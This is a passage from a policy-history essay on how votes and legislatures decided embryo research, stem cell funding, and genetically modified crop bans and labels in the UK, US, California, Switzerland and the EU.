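American patients had the same disease and much the same arguments as British ones. Their main disadvantage was procedural. British ministers had to put the question to Parliament, so families and scientists knew when the decision would come and whom they had to persuade. Congress did not have to vote on the treatment itself, and supporters of the ban could renew it by copying a paragraph into the next budget bill. Bishop wanted the health committees to decide, but the rider left them no urgent reason to. Opinion polls don't clearly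 favour either side, because many Americans approve of preventing disease in babies but dislike the embryo research involved.

In November 2025 Congress included the rider in the law that reopened the government after a shutdown. That law covered spending until 30 September 2026. In June 2026 the House passed a budget bill for the following year by 212 to 210, according to Power 107's *U.S. House narrowly passes bill to fund USDA, FDA in 2027*. The House Appropriations Committee's summary lists "retaining the gene editing provision" among the bill's achievements. When Congress misses its deadline, as it often does, temporary funding laws normally carry the old conditions forward. The rider was designed to last one year but has therefore survived for more than a decade, which fits the finding that policies persist after attention moves on.

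### The 14-day limit in late 2026

The British limit has lasted longer still, but for its first quarter-century it restrained hardly anyone, because scientists could not keep embryos alive for 14 days. They came close in 2016. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics explains that laboratories now destroy embryos at 14 days because the law requires it. Researchers particularly want to study the third and fourth weeks of development, when the heart and nervous system begin to form. To study development after about 28 days, they can use tissue donated after miscarriages and abortions.

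In 2024 the HFEA recommended extending the limit to 28 days, at the annual conference of the Progress Educational Trust, a charity that grew out of Progress (Progress Educational Trust, *UK regulator recommends extending human embryo research limit to 28 days*). On 8 December 2026, after an 18-month review, the Nuffield Council on Bioethics (2026), an independent advisory body, recommended 30 days. Under its proposal, scientists would have to justify a specific time limit for each project, and the HFEA would enforce it. The extra two days would improve the chance of observing the last stage in the closure of the neural tube, which becomes the brain and spinal cord.

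The review included a citizens' summit with 110 participants. *伦理机构建议英国放宽人类胚胎体外培养限制至30天* (许, 2026) reports that they supported an extension for the sake of better health but were less willing to accept 56 days, which the council also considered. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to report from an independent ethics body*, Norah Fogarty, a researcher at King's College London, defends the size of the group as normal for such exercises.

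Anna Smajdor, a philosopher at the University of Oslo, doubts how much the participants' support means. They heard about the likely benefits from scientists, who have the most to gain from an extension and whose earlier promises about embryonic stem cells now look exaggerated. She also wonders whether the limit was ever a moral constraint, since scientists began asking for a longer one as soon as it affected them. Her criticism would apply equally to Progress's promises in the 1980s, although embryo testing did become a routine treatment. The review's funding adds to her concern. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *Reviewing the 14-day rule for human embryo research* states that Wellcome, a major funder of biomedical research, paid for it.

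The legal limit is still 14 days. In July 2025 the health minister, Baroness Merron, replied to a question in Parliament that her department had no current plans to extend it (Parallel Parliament, *Human Embryo Experiments*, 2025). According to HFEA minutes (HFEA, 2026), the government's legislative programme for 2026 included two bills of interest to the HFEA, but neither was a new fertility law. In a Lords debate in June, Baroness Deech, a former chair of the HFEA, asked for a power to extend the limit by regulation, as Parliament had done for mitochondrial donation. Winston, now a Labour peer, said in the same debate that the HFEA was "no longer fit for purpose" (Parallel Parliament, 2026). Supporters of an extension need parliamentary time, which Powell's supporters failed to get in 1985, and the government has not offered any.

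## Embryonic stem cells: presidential limits and California's ballot measures

British law regulates embryo research regardless of who funds it, whereas the American government has mainly decided what taxpayers will fund. An American laboratory with private money could therefore do work that no federal grant would support. When scientists isolated human embryonic stem cells in 1998, the main political question in the United States was who would pay to study them. Congress and successive presidents disagreed for years, and in 2004 California's voters agreed to pay for much of the research.

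### The cells and where they come from

A few days after fertilisation, an embryo is a hollow ball of cells. The inner cells are pluripotent, meaning they can become any of the body's more than 200 cell types. Stem cells from adult tissue are more limited; those in bone marrow, for example, mainly make blood. James Thomson, a biologist at the University of Wisconsin, was the first to take pluripotent cells from human embryos and keep them growing in a laboratory. The descendants of one embryo's cells form a "line", which can multiply almost indefinitely, so many laboratories can share it. Scientists hoped to grow replacement tissue from these lines, such as insulin-producing cells for people with diabetes.

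Removing stem cells from an embryo destroys it. Most of the embryos come from IVF patients who no longer need them. *The California Stem Cell Initiative* (Adelson and Weinberg, 2010) cites a conservative estimate of 400,000 frozen embryos in the United States, though many patients still hoped to use theirs. People who believe that an embryo has the moral status of a person regard its destruction as killing, even if the clinic would otherwise throw it away. Supporters of the research reply that an embryo nobody will transfer to a womb has no future to lose. The two sides also disagree about whether a scientist who uses an existing stem cell line shares responsibility for the embryo's destruction, and federal policy has depended heavily on the answer.

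### Federal money from 1996 to 2026

In 1994 an advisory panel recommended that the NIH fund a range of embryo research. According to The New Atlantis' *The Stem Cell Debates*, the panel's chairman warned of an "extremely high level of public ignorance" about human reproduction, which opponents could exploit. President Clinton refused to fund the creation of embryos for research, and the Republicans who took control of Congress in 1995 went further with a rider, the Dickey-Wicker amendment, which became law in January 1996. It forbids the use of federal health funds for research that creates or destroys human embryos, and Congress has renewed it every year, as it has the 2015 rider on embryo modification. Nobody had isolated human embryonic stem cells by 1996, so pollsters could not yet ask about them. Thomson later isolated them with money from Geron, a biotechnology company.

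In 1999 the health department's chief lawyer, Harriet Rabb, concluded that a stem cell is not an embryo, and that federal grants could therefore pay for research on a stem cell line as long as somebody else had paid to make it. The NIH issued guidelines on this basis in August 2000 and invited applications, but George W. Bush became president before it awarded any grants.

On 9 August 2001 Bush announced a compromise: federal money could support research on embryonic stem cell lines that already existed, but not on any created later. He reasoned that the embryos used to make the existing lines were already dead, so funding research on those lines would not encourage anyone to destroy more. States and private donors could still fund any stem cell research. Most Americans at first supported the policy, with about 60% approving of the decision in a Gallup poll that week.

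The compromise worked less well in the laboratory. Scientists had grown most of the existing lines on mouse cells, which contaminated them and made them poor candidates for treating patients. Anyone who wanted to study newer lines had to keep that work completely separate from federally funded work, which meant raising private money and setting up another laboratory with its own staff, equipment and supplies. Fred Gage, a neuroscientist at the Salk Institute in San Diego, said in The Scientist's *Bush and Science at Loggerheads* that he was limiting his effort in the field.

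Public support grew over the next few years. The share of Americans who told Gallup the research was morally acceptable rose from 52% in 2002 to 64% in 2007. Congress passed a bill to fund research on newer lines from surplus IVF embryos, by 63–37 in the Senate. In July 2006 Bush vetoed it, the first veto of his presidency, and nearly six in ten Americans told Gallup they disapproved. The House voted 235–193 to override him, well short of the two-thirds it needed. He vetoed a similar bill in June 2007. By then there was a clear representation gap, which persisted because a president with firm convictions needed the support of only a third of one chamber to sustain a veto.

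The 2008 election offered little choice on the issue, since Barack Obama and John McCain had both voted for the 2006 bill as senators. On 9 March 2009 Obama removed Bush's cut-off date by executive order. He cited public support as one of his reasons, according to *Patient and public perspectives on cell and gene therapies*. In a Gallup poll in February 2009, just over half of Americans wanted to ease or remove the limits on funding, while about four in ten wanted to keep them or end the funding. The majority for loosening the limits was smaller than the majority that considered the research morally acceptable.

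Obama could not repeal Dickey-Wicker, so federal money still cannot pay for making a new stem cell line. Two scientists who worked with adult stem cells argued in court that research on an existing line was part of the same research that had destroyed the embryo. A judge suspended federal funding for embryonic stem cell research in August 2010, but an appeals court ruled for the government the following year. Federal policy has therefore relied on Rabb's distinction between the cells and the embryo for more than a decade.

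Obama's order was still in force in 2025. On 23 January 2026, under President Trump, the NIH stopped approving new lines while it studied whether other kinds of cell could replace embryonic ones. NIH (2026) said scientists with federal grants could still use the 503 lines already on its register. The agency had not added a line since December 2023, so the pause had little immediate effect. The main stem cell research society objected, according to Progress Educational Trust's *Stem cell society objects to human embryonic stem cell registry pause*. Gallup's polls provide no evidence that voters wanted the pause.

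### Proposition 71

Robert Klein, a wealthy Californian property developer whose son had type 1 diabetes, had already lobbied Congress for diabetes research with a charity, the Juvenile Diabetes Research Foundation. After Bush's announcement, he brought patient groups together with leading scientists and rich donors from finance and entertainment. Adelson and Weinberg interviewed 17 people on both sides and found that even Klein's critics credited him with what followed.

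The group first worked with Deborah Ortiz, a state senator. Her 2002 law declared that California permitted all forms of stem cell research but provided no money, and a tax increase would have needed a supermajority in the legislature. Ortiz later fell out with Klein's allies over who should control the campaign. A ballot measure allowed Klein's group to write the law itself, because California's legislature cannot alter a citizens' measure before the vote. The campaign reported 1.1 million signatures, nearly twice the 598,105 it needed, according to Ballotpedia's *California Proposition 71, Stem Cell Research Initiative (2004)*.

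The proposal had four main parts:

- It wrote a right to conduct stem cell research into the state constitution.
- It created a grant-making agency, the California Institute for Regenerative Medicine (CIRM).
- It let the state borrow $3 billion for the agency by selling bonds, at no more than $350 million a year. Repayment would take 30 years and cost about another $3 billion in interest.
- It barred the legislature from amending the law before 2008, and after that required a supermajority and the governor's signature.

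Kaiser Daily Women's Health Policy Report's *California Voters Divided in Support of Ballot Measure* (2004) describes an August 2004 poll in which Californians were almost evenly divided on the measure. Supporters raised $24.33 million in 2004 and opponents raised $499,287, according to Ballotpedia's *California Proposition 14, Stem Cell Research Institute Bond Initiative (2020)*. Klein gave $3.15 million, and the venture capitalist John Doerr and his wife Ann gave almost $2 million each. Beliefnet (2004) lists Bill Gates and Paul Allen, the founders of Microsoft, among the other donors, and reports that nearly half of the opposition's money came from Howard Ahmanson Jr., an evangelical millionaire.

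The campaign relied on claims that cures were near, according to the Center for Genetics and Society's *The California Institute for Regenerative Medicine and Proposition 71*. The Center supported stem cell research but opposed the measure. Republican governor Arnold Schwarzenegger and more than 20 Nobel laureates endorsed it. His party opposed it because of the cost, and the Catholic Church and anti-abortion groups opposed it for moral reasons.

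On 2 November the measure won by 59% to 41%. The money probably mattered, given how close the August poll was, but its effect is hard to separate from other influences. Many Californians wanted to vote against Bush's policy, and the measure let them do so. Its support extended beyond Democrats protesting against Bush, since it received about 270,000 more votes in the state than John Kerry, the Democratic presidential candidate, did that day.

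Swiss voters also approved a law that month allowing embryonic stem cell research on surplus embryos. *Voting on Embryonic Stem Cell Research* compares how Swiss citizens and members of parliament voted on the same bill and finds the citizens more supportive. Direct votes may therefore have favoured this research for reasons that had little to do with Klein's campaign.

Taxpayer and anti-abortion groups challenged Proposition 71 in court. They lost, but the lawsuits delayed bond sales for about three years. CIRM operated on loans and donations and made its first grants in April 2006.

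### Did American research fall behind?

Furman, Murray and Stern (2012), in *Growing Stem Cells*, estimated what Bush's limits did to American research. They could not observe the same country without the policy, so they used another field for comparison:

1. They took 16 early papers on human embryonic stem cells from an NIH list of June 2001 and counted how often later papers cited them, as a sign that scientists were building on the work.
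2. They separated the citing papers by whether the main contact author worked in the United States or abroad.
3. They did the same for 51 early papers on RNA interference, a way of switching genes off. That field also took off after an American breakthrough in 1998, but Bush's policy did not affect it.
4. They used the gap between American and foreign citations in RNA interference to predict what the gap in stem cells would have been without the policy.

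Overall, American output was 35–40% below the predicted level. The shortfall was 59% in 2002 and 2003 and 29% from 2004 to 2007, and by 2007 the researchers could no longer distinguish it from zero. Output recovered almost completely after 2003 at the top 25 American universities, but only partly at other American institutions. Rich universities could replace federal money. Harvard, for example, founded a stem cell institute in 2004 and had raised about $50 million from donors by 2006. American papers with foreign coauthors fell below the predicted level only in 2001. State grants cannot explain the start of the recovery, because hardly any had arrived by 2004.

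The timing raises one doubt about the estimate. American output was already 51% below the prediction in 2001, but Bush announced his policy only that August, and research usually takes six months to a year to be published. Furman and colleagues attribute the early fall to uncertainty after the 2000 election, when the NIH put its planned grants on hold, though something else may have contributed. They found similar results when they compared the stem cell papers with neighbouring papers in the same journals, which makes it less likely that the fall was just a peculiarity of RNA interference.

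Vakili, McGahan and colleagues (2015), in *Progress in Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research in the United States*, found no significant overall effect of the presidential limits. American scientists contributed 34% of the 1,847 papers on human embryonic stem cells published between 1999 and 2010, the same as their share of papers on RNA interference. Moon and Cho (2014), in *Differential Impact of Science Policy on Subfields of Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research*, found that the American share of stem cell papers rose from 22% in 1998–2001 to 31% in 2006–2008, while the American share of RNA interference papers fell from 47% to 34%.

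These results conflict less than they seem to. Vakili and colleagues report that scientists published only 42 papers on human embryonic stem cells in the first five years after Thomson's discovery. A slump in those years would barely show in a total of 1,847, and Moon and Cho's starting figure of 22% must come from a few dozen papers at most. Vakili and colleagues also noticed an early lag. The limits therefore probably held American research back for two or three years without lasting damage to its total output. They had a clearer effect on who did the research and where, as more of it moved to rich universities, states with their own funds, and partnerships with scientists in permissive countries.

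Bush was the first president to release federal money for embryonic stem cell research, and the NIH spent about $24 million on it in 2005. His policy allowed less federally funded research than Clinton's guidelines would have, but a stricter reading of Dickey-Wicker would have allowed none.

### What California's money changed

Alberta and colleagues (2015) measured the effect of state funding in California, Connecticut, Maryland and New York by comparing each state's share of American papers on embryonic and reprogrammed stem cells with its share in fields that had no special state fund. California's share of embryonic stem cell papers grew from about 25% in 2002–2003 to more than 40%, according to California Stem Cell Report's *The California Stem Cell Agency and "Over-Performance"* (2015). Georgia Tech's *State funding boosts stem cell research in California, other states* reports that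 Californians contributed to 42% of these papers in 2012–2013 but only 18% of cancer papers.

Between 2010 and 2013, about 55% of Californian papers on embryonic stem cells acknowledged state money. In Connecticut, which had done very little of this research before it committed $100 million, the figure since 2006 was about 67%. The figure was about 3% in Maryland and New York, whose shares of stem cell papers stayed close to their shares of papers in other fields.

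The increase in California is so large that the money very likely had some effect. It doesn't show that the country produced more research overall, because a higher share for one state means a lower share for the others, and some scientists may have moved to California from elsewhere. California also had an early lead. A follow-up, *State performance in pluripotent and adult stem cell research, 2009-2016* (2018), found unusually strong output in Wisconsin too, where Thomson had made his discovery.

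Much of California's spending went to research outside the federal funding gap that voters had heard about. Aaron Levine, who led the 2015 study, had found earlier that only 18% of CIRM's money through 2009 went to grants clearly ineligible for federal funding. The rest went at least partly to work that the NIH might have supported, though with its limited budget it might have turned down many of the projects.

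### Proposition 14

CIRM stopped accepting applications for new projects in July 2019 because its money was running out. Klein filed another measure that October, asking for $5.5 billion. He contributed $8.08 million, much of it spent on collecting signatures, and no organised opposition emerged.

| | Proposition 71 (2004) | Proposition 14 (2020) |
|---|---|---|
| Bonds | $3 billion | $5.5 billion |
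| Estimated cost with interest | $6 billion | $7.8 billion |
| Contributions in favour | $24.33 million | $19.73 million |
| Contributions against | $499,287 | $1,350 |
| Yes vote | 59.05% | 51.09% |

The original argument for state funding had largely ceased to apply by 2020 because Obama had lifted the federal limits. CapRadio reported that opponents thought the NIH and private companies could now pay for the work. Most of the state's major newspapers recommended a No vote on the 2020 measure, partly because the pandemic had left California short of money. It passed by 366,464 votes, so it would have failed if about 183,000 people had switched sides. Freitas-Groff found little evidence that policies survive by creating beneficiaries who defend them, but some beneficiaries did defend this one. The University of California's governing board endorsed the measure, and the university's campuses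 were eligible for the grants.

Voters could also judge the first $3 billion by its results. The campaign's official argument listed 92 clinical trials that the FDA had allowed and more than 2,900 medical discoveries. The number of trials measures research activity, but most experimental treatments never reach patients outside a trial. Advocates also pointed to two approved cancer treatments that CIRM had helped fund, according to The Bond Buyer's *California's $5.5 billion stem cell measure headed for passage*. Both are pills for blood cancers, not transplants of embryonic cells. CIRM had also supported a therapy that used children's own blood stem cells to give them the working immune systems they were born without.

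KFF Health News' *Californians Asked to Pony Up for Stem Cell Research* concluded in 2020 that the agency had not produced many cures or much revenue. Grant recipients had to share income from their inventions with the state, which had received $352,560 by 2019. These results fell well short of what the 2004 campaign had led voters to expect, but they do not prove that the research was a mistake, because sixteen years is a short time for developing a new kind of medicine.

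### Objections to funding science by ballot

The Los Angeles Times' *Benefits of Stem Cell Bond Issue in Question* objected in 2004 that Klein's group had deliberately avoided the legislature, whose job is to compare competing uses for public money. Voters could approve or reject the stem cell spending, but they could not choose to spend the $3 billion on roads, schools or a wider programme of medical research. Klein replied that he did not want the programme "encumbered by lots of political considerations". His reason was practical, since laboratories cannot plan around money that may be cut in the next budget, and federal policy had just changed abruptly. But the measure could have guaranteed funding for ten years without limiting the legislature's power to correct mistakes, so the objection is stronger against the restrictions on amendment than against the funding.

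CIRM's board had 29 members, many of them from the universities, companies and patient groups that stood to gain from its grants. Reviewers from outside California scored the applications, but the board decided which to fund. After the Institute of Medicine criticised this arrangement in 2012, members from institutions eligible for grants stopped voting on individual awards. Proposition 14 enlarged the board to 35 members, and Marcy Darnovsky of the Center for Genetics and Society complained that it did nothing about the agency's built-in conflicts of interest. Such conflicts are a predictable result when an outside group writes a law that nobody can revise before the vote. Legislators who had to bargain with opponents would probably have demanded a more independent board.

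The discovery of induced pluripotent stem cells may have mattered more than any of these votes. These reprogrammed cells can do much of what embryonic stem cells do, and they can be made without destroying an embryo. Shinya Yamanaka of Kyoto University made them from adult mouse cells in 2006 by adding four genes, and in 2007 his team and Thomson's each made them from human cells. American funding limits can hardly explain Yamanaka's success, since he worked in Japan, though Bush's supporters saw it as vindication of his policy. Yamanaka also relied on knowledge from embryonic stem cells to help him choose the genes.

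Embryonic cells remain useful despite the development of reprogrammed cells. In a diabetes trial that the company Vertex reported in 2025, ten of 12 people no longer needed insulin a year after receiving cells grown from an embryonic line. But NIH funding for embryonic cells has been roughly flat since 2019, while funding for reprogrammed cells has risen steadily. California could fund research on reprogrammed cells as well as embryonic ones because Proposition 71 defined stem cell research broadly. By early 2015, about 240 of CIRM's 667 awards involved embryonic cells and just over 100 involved reprogrammed ones.

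## Genetically modified crops: Swiss votes and American food labels

A genetically modified (GM) crop carries DNA that scientists have inserted or altered in a laboratory, most often so that the plant survives a weedkiller or makes its own insecticide. American farmers began planting GM crops on a large scale in 1996. Swiss voters have twice decided whether to forbid the technology, voting on genetic engineering in 1998 and on GM crops in 2005. American voters mostly had a say only on whether companies must label the food.

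### A ban that the Swiss rejected

Swiss citizens can force a national vote on a constitutional amendment by collecting 100,000 signatures. Times Higher Education's *Swiss risk losing role* traces the Gene Protection Initiative to 1992. The initiative had 111,063 signatures and the support of about 70 organisations, including animal protection, environmental and religious groups. It would have banned GM animals, the release of GM organisms outdoors, and patents on GM plants and animals. According to BioWorld, it would also have required researchers to show that their work was useful and that no other approach existed.

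The ban on GM animals made the vote about medicine as much as farming, because laboratories use modified mice to study human disease. Scientists marched in Zurich, and BioCentury's *The Swiss face their biotech fears* describes Nobel laureates, politicians and industrialists campaigning in the streets. The drug companies Roche and Novartis paid for much of the No campaign. Press reports put their spending at either 35 million or 8 million Swiss francs, according to Clinica's *Swiss reject genetic protection bill*, so both figures are uncertain.

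Days before the vote, Times Higher Education's *Swiss take genes to the polls* (1998) reported that the two sides were about level, with many people undecided. On 7 June 1998, 66.7% voted No and the initiative lost in every canton, so most of the undecided must have voted No. The Christian Science Monitor's *Wary Europe Enters Biotech Age* attributed the result mainly to economic fears, since medicines were the country's top export. The government was also already preparing stricter legislation, so voters who wanted genetic engineering regulated but not banned could safely vote No.

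### The moratorium of 2005

That legislation became the Gene Technology Act, in force from 2004. Parliament rejected several proposals to add a moratorium on GM crops, as Menzi (2010) recounts in *Denkpause bei Gentechprodukten*. Farmers, environmentalists and consumer groups then launched an initiative for a five-year ban on importing or selling GM seeds and plants for growing, or GM farm animals. Imported GM food remained legal.

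The government thought the moratorium pointless. The Act already banned GM farm animals and required growers to complete a long permit procedure, and no Swiss farmer had ever planted a GM crop. The upper house rejected the initiative by 32 to 7. The lower house tied, and its president broke the tie by voting against it.

The main difference between this coalition and the one that lost in 1998 was the Swiss Farmers' Union. Its politicians persuaded seven cantonal branches of each of two parties on the centre-right and right to defy their national leadership, and Hirter (2005) thinks this disunity helped the Yes side. The farmers had a commercial motive, because they hoped to sell Swiss food at home and abroad as free of genetic engineering. Medical research was not at stake, so the drug companies had less reason to fight, and the campaign was fairly quiet.

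On 27 November 2005 the initiative won 55.7% of the vote and every canton. The business federation economiesuisse regretted the result in *Auftrag für mehr Forschung und liberale Öffnungszeiten* (2005) but called the moratorium irrelevant in practice, because the permit rules would hardly have allowed commercial growing within five years anyway.

### NRP 59

Supporters of the moratorium had argued that it would give scientists time to fill gaps in knowledge. In response, the government started National Research Programme 59 (NRP 59) in December 2005 to study the benefits and risks of GM plants. The Swiss National Science Foundation ran the programme with 12 million francs of public money. About 30 projects covered soil life, insects, the spread of genes to wild plants, economics, law and public opinion.

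Scientists ran outdoor trials of wheat they had modified to resist mildew, a fungal disease. Some lines that did well in the greenhouse yielded far less in the field and caught more ergot, a poisonous fungus. Public hostility also made the trials more expensive. In June 2008 masked activists destroyed part of the Zurich plot. Thomas Bernauer and colleagues later calculated that every euro spent on research in these trials required another 78 cents for security, 31 cents for biosafety measures and 17 cents for official supervision.

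The final report came out in August 2012. The researchers found no harm to health or the environment that they could attribute to genetic engineering itself, and they thought GM and other crops could coexist in Switzerland if farmers kept them apart. But they expected the GM varieties then on sale to bring Swiss farmers little economic benefit, because most of them were suited to large farms growing maize, soya or cotton.

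Parliament extended the moratorium again four months later. This would be hard to defend on safety grounds alone, but the farmers' union cared more about its market position than about toxicology, and the report gave farmers no strong reason to change their minds. Nobody had settled the rules for keeping GM and non-GM crops apart either, and the government's 2013 proposal met wide opposition. Roche and Novartis did not need GM crops, so the industry with the most political influence in 1998 had little to gain from ending the moratorium.

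### Five extensions

The moratorium expires unless parliament renews it, which parliament has done five times.

| Parliament's decision | New end date | Main reason for the extension |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | November 2013 | NRP 59 was unfinished |
| 2012 | End of 2017 | Rules for separating GM and other crops were unsettled |
| 2017 | End of 2021 | Parliament rejected the government's rules on separation |
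| 2022 | End of 2025 | The legal treatment of gene-edited plants was unclear |
| 2025 | End of 2030 | A separate law on gene-edited plants was not ready |

The Federal Council gave the first reason in *GMO-free agriculture* in 2009. By the 2020s the argument had moved from older GM crops to gene editing, which can change a plant's own DNA without adding any from another species. During the 2021 debate, the lower house refused to exempt gene-edited plants and passed its version of the extension by 144 votes to 27, according to AgroPages' *National Council must report on coexistence and liability*. In the final compromise, parliament told the government to draft rules for these plants by mid-2024.

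The government missed that deadline, partly because it wanted to see what the EU would do. The lower house's science committee (Kommission für Wissenschaft, Bildung und Kultur des Nationalrates) proposed extending the moratorium by two years in *Verlängerung des bestehenden Gentechnik-Moratoriums* (2024), but the government asked for five. The lower house approved the five-year extension in March 2025 by 153 votes to 42, according to Bluewin's *National Council wants to extend genetic engineering moratorium by five years* (2025), and Swissinfo reports that nobody in the upper house voted against it.

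The results of the close referendums described earlier mostly lasted because few people cared enough to reopen them. The Swiss moratorium is unusual because legislators have had to reconsider it every few years, so they could not have forgotten about it. Large majorities have kept it each time, though some legislators were probably avoiding a difficult decision, since an extension offends nobody very much.

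Both camps dislike the government's draft law on gene-edited plants. Schweizer Allianz Gentechfrei's *Neues Gentechnik-Spezialgesetz hebelt Vorsorgeprinzip aus und führt Konsument:innen in die Irre* (2025) argues that the law weakens risk assessment and consumers' freedom of choice. The alliance brings together environmental, consumer and farming groups and is funded by donations and members' contributions. The association scienceindustries (2026), which is funded by chemical and drug companies, objects that the law's conditions are so strict that nobody could grow or import the plants in practice.

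In February 2026, opponents of GM food tried to force another vote by submitting an initiative that would require labels and a full risk assessment for every GM organism. Swissinfo's *Swiss anti-GMO initiative handed in at Bern* reported 137,000 supporters. After a recount, officials accepted about 96,200 signatures, fewer than the 100,000 required. The organisers believe that at least 5,000 valid signatures went missing and have filed a criminal complaint, according to Swissinfo's *Legal complaint after Swiss food safety initiative fails*.

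### The European Union

The EU reached a similar position without a referendum. From October 1998 to May 2004 it approved no new GM crops, because a group of governments blocked approvals until they got stricter rules on labelling and tracing. The United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the World Trade Organization, whose panel ruled in 2006 that the halt had broken trade law. Approvals for import resumed, but since 2015 member states have been able to ban farmers from growing an approved crop, and more than half have done so. Farmers in the EU grow only one GM crop, an insect-resistant maize, mostly in Spain.

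In 2018 the EU's highest court ruled that GM law also covers gene-edited plants. The new Regulation 2026/1388, adopted on 17 June 2026, will loosen this rule from 17 July 2028, according to the European Commission. Category 1 plants have a limited number of changes that conventional breeding could also have produced. Breeders will be able to sell them much like ordinary varieties, with a label on the seed but none on the food. Plants that tolerate weedkillers or make insecticides cannot qualify for Category 1. All plants with more complex changes fall into Category 2 and will still need a risk assessment, an authorisation and a label. Schuller (2026), in *Gentech*, describes Swiss opponents' fear that unlabelled imports will undermine Switzerland's rules. The regulation does not change the rules for gene-edited farm animals and microorganisms, as Regnault-Roger, Thibier and Pezzotti (2026)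 point out in *UPDATE ON GENE EDITING IN AGRICULTURE IN THE EU*.

### Labels on the ballot in California and Washington

A national ban on growing GM crops was never likely in the United States, so campaigners concentrated on labels. Around nine in ten Americans told pollsters they wanted GM food labelled, but federal law did not require it.

Pamm Larry, a grandmother from northern California, started the campaign for what became Proposition 37. The measure would have required labels on most GM food sold in the state's shops and stopped companies from calling such food "natural". It exempted restaurant meals, alcohol, and meat from animals that had eaten GM feed. The main funders included organic food companies, an organic consumers' group and the health-products business of Joseph Mercola, an alternative-medicine promoter. Supporters spent about $9 million.

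Opponents spent about $46 million. Monsanto, then the leading seller of GM seed, gave more than $8 million, and DuPont, PepsiCo and other large companies gave millions more. In their advertisements, opponents attacked the exemptions, predicted frivolous lawsuits and warned that the measure would add hundreds of dollars a year to a family's grocery bill. That estimate came from a study the No campaign had commissioned.

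Support for the measure fell sharply before the vote. In September 2012, a University of Southern California and Los Angeles Times poll found 61% in favour and 25% against. By late October the split was 44% to 42%, and on 6 November the measure lost by 51.4% to 48.6%, a margin of about 350,000 votes out of 12.5 million.

Washington State's vote on Initiative 522 a year later went almost the same way. Support in the Elway Poll fell from 66% in September 2013 to 46% in October, and the measure lost with 48.9% of the vote. Opponents spent about $22 million and supporters roughly $8 million. Half of the opponents' money came from the Grocery Manufacturers Association, a trade group that had collected it from food companies while keeping their names off the public record. The state sued, and a court fined the association $18 million. In 2014 a labelling measure in Oregon lost by 837 votes out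 of 1.5 million.

The results were so close that the money could easily have decided all three votes, but the early polls were also a poor guide because people readily agree to almost any label when the question mentions no cost. In a January 2015 survey at Oklahoma State University, 82% of Americans supported mandatory labels on GM food, and 80% supported them on food containing DNA, which nearly all food does. Some of the fall in support in California therefore came from voters hearing an argument against labels for the first time. It is much harder to say how far support would have fallen if both sides had had equal budgets.

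### Vermont's law and the federal override

The campaign for labels did better in a legislature. In May 2014 Vermont became the first state to pass a labelling law that did not depend on other states acting first. Consumer and organic farming groups, funded largely by members and donations, had lobbied for it. From 1 July 2016, the law required covered foods in Vermont's shops to carry words such as "produced with genetic engineering", and companies faced fines of up to $1,000 a day for each unlabelled product.

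National food companies did not want to print separate labels for Vermont, which has fewer than 650,000 people. The Grocery Manufacturers Association sued but failed to get the state's labeling law suspended. In January 2016, Campbell Soup said it would label its products nationwide. General Mills, Mars and Kellogg soon announced similar plans, so for a few months Vermont was in effect setting labels for the whole United States.

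The industry wanted Congress to preempt state laws and keep labelling voluntary. The House passed such a bill in 2015, but it stalled in the Senate. In July 2016 the Senate passed a compromise by 63 to 30 and the House passed it by 306 to 117. President Obama signed it on 29 July, four weeks after Vermont's law took effect. It overrode state labelling laws immediately. Its supporters had argued against a patchwork of state rules, as companies have since done about AI.

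In return, the federal law made disclosure mandatory throughout the country. It left most of the details to the Department of Agriculture, which required compliance from January 2022. The result differed from Vermont's law in several ways:

- A company could choose between words, a symbol, and a code that shoppers scan with a phone. A study that Congress had ordered found that most participants had technical trouble with the codes.
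- The label used the unfamiliar word "bioengineered" instead of "genetically modified" or "genetic engineering".
- The definition covered only food that contains modified genetic material which conventional breeding could not have produced. The department therefore left out most refined sugar and oil from GM crops, because processing removes the detectable DNA.
- The law set no fines and gave the department no power to recall unlabelled food.

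Industry gained a single national rule, years of delay and a much less conspicuous label, but not the voluntary system it had asked for. Congress would probably have passed nothing without Vermont's law, so the campaigners changed national policy more by winning in one small legislature than by narrowly losing three popular votes. The dispute over details continued in the courts, and in October 2025 a federal appeals court ruled that the Department of Agriculture had been wrong to exclude highly refined foods.

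### What happened in the fields

Farmers now grow GM crops on more than 200 million hectares, 75 million of them in the United States (Wüst 2026, *Neue Züchtungsverfahren (NZV) heute und morgen*). If Swiss farmers grew GM crops on all of Switzerland's roughly 400,000 hectares of arable land, the world total would be about 0.2% higher.

The moratorium kept the area planted with GM crops in Switzerland at zero, where it had been before. Without any vote, the area would probably still have stayed close to zero for years, because the permit rules were strict and the large supermarket chains did not want to stock GM food. Toblerone's maker had recalled 500 tons of chocolate in 1997 because it contained GM soya. Swiss shops sell practically no GM food, but the vote did not cause this, since importing food and feed from approved GM crops has been legal throughout the moratorium. Germany and France,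 which held no referendum, also ended up with no commercial GM crops.

The moratorium may matter more from now on. Breeders are using gene editing on potatoes, apples and vines, which Swiss farmers do grow, and disease-resistant varieties would let them spray much less. If the EU's new rules work as planned, farmers in neighbouring countries could be planting varieties that Swiss farmers cannot use.

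The 1998 vote had a clearer effect on research, because a Yes would have stopped field trials and work with GM animals. The moratorium allows trials, though few scientists run them. Since 2014 the government has maintained a guarded trial site near Zurich. The site costs about 750,000 francs a year according to Schweizer Allianz Gentechfrei (2025), which complains that it has produced nothing useful for Swiss farming. Roche and Novartis kept their headquarters and large laboratories in Basel. In the best-known departure from Europe, the chemical company BASF moved the headquarters of its plant biotechnology business from Germany to North Carolina in 2012, citing a lack of acceptance in Europe.

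The Swiss moratorium on genetically modified crops has done little harm to trade. The United States and Canada told the World Trade Organization that the extension before last was protectionist, but the National Council's Science, Education and Culture Committee found no discernible effect of the moratorium on the Swiss economy.

The American labelling votes had no visible effect on what farmers planted, but buyers' decisions did. Monsanto sold an insect-resistant potato from the mid-1990s but dropped it in 2001 after large processors and fast-food chains rejected it. In 2004 it shelved a weedkiller-tolerant wheat, mainly because American and Canadian growers feared losing customers in Europe and Japan. American regulators did not clear a GM wheat for planting until 2024. Foreign consumers, retailers and import rules had helped to delay GM wheat in the United States by about twenty years.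 The technology went mostly into animal feed, cotton and processed ingredients, which shoppers seldom notice.

### Considered values or spread fears?

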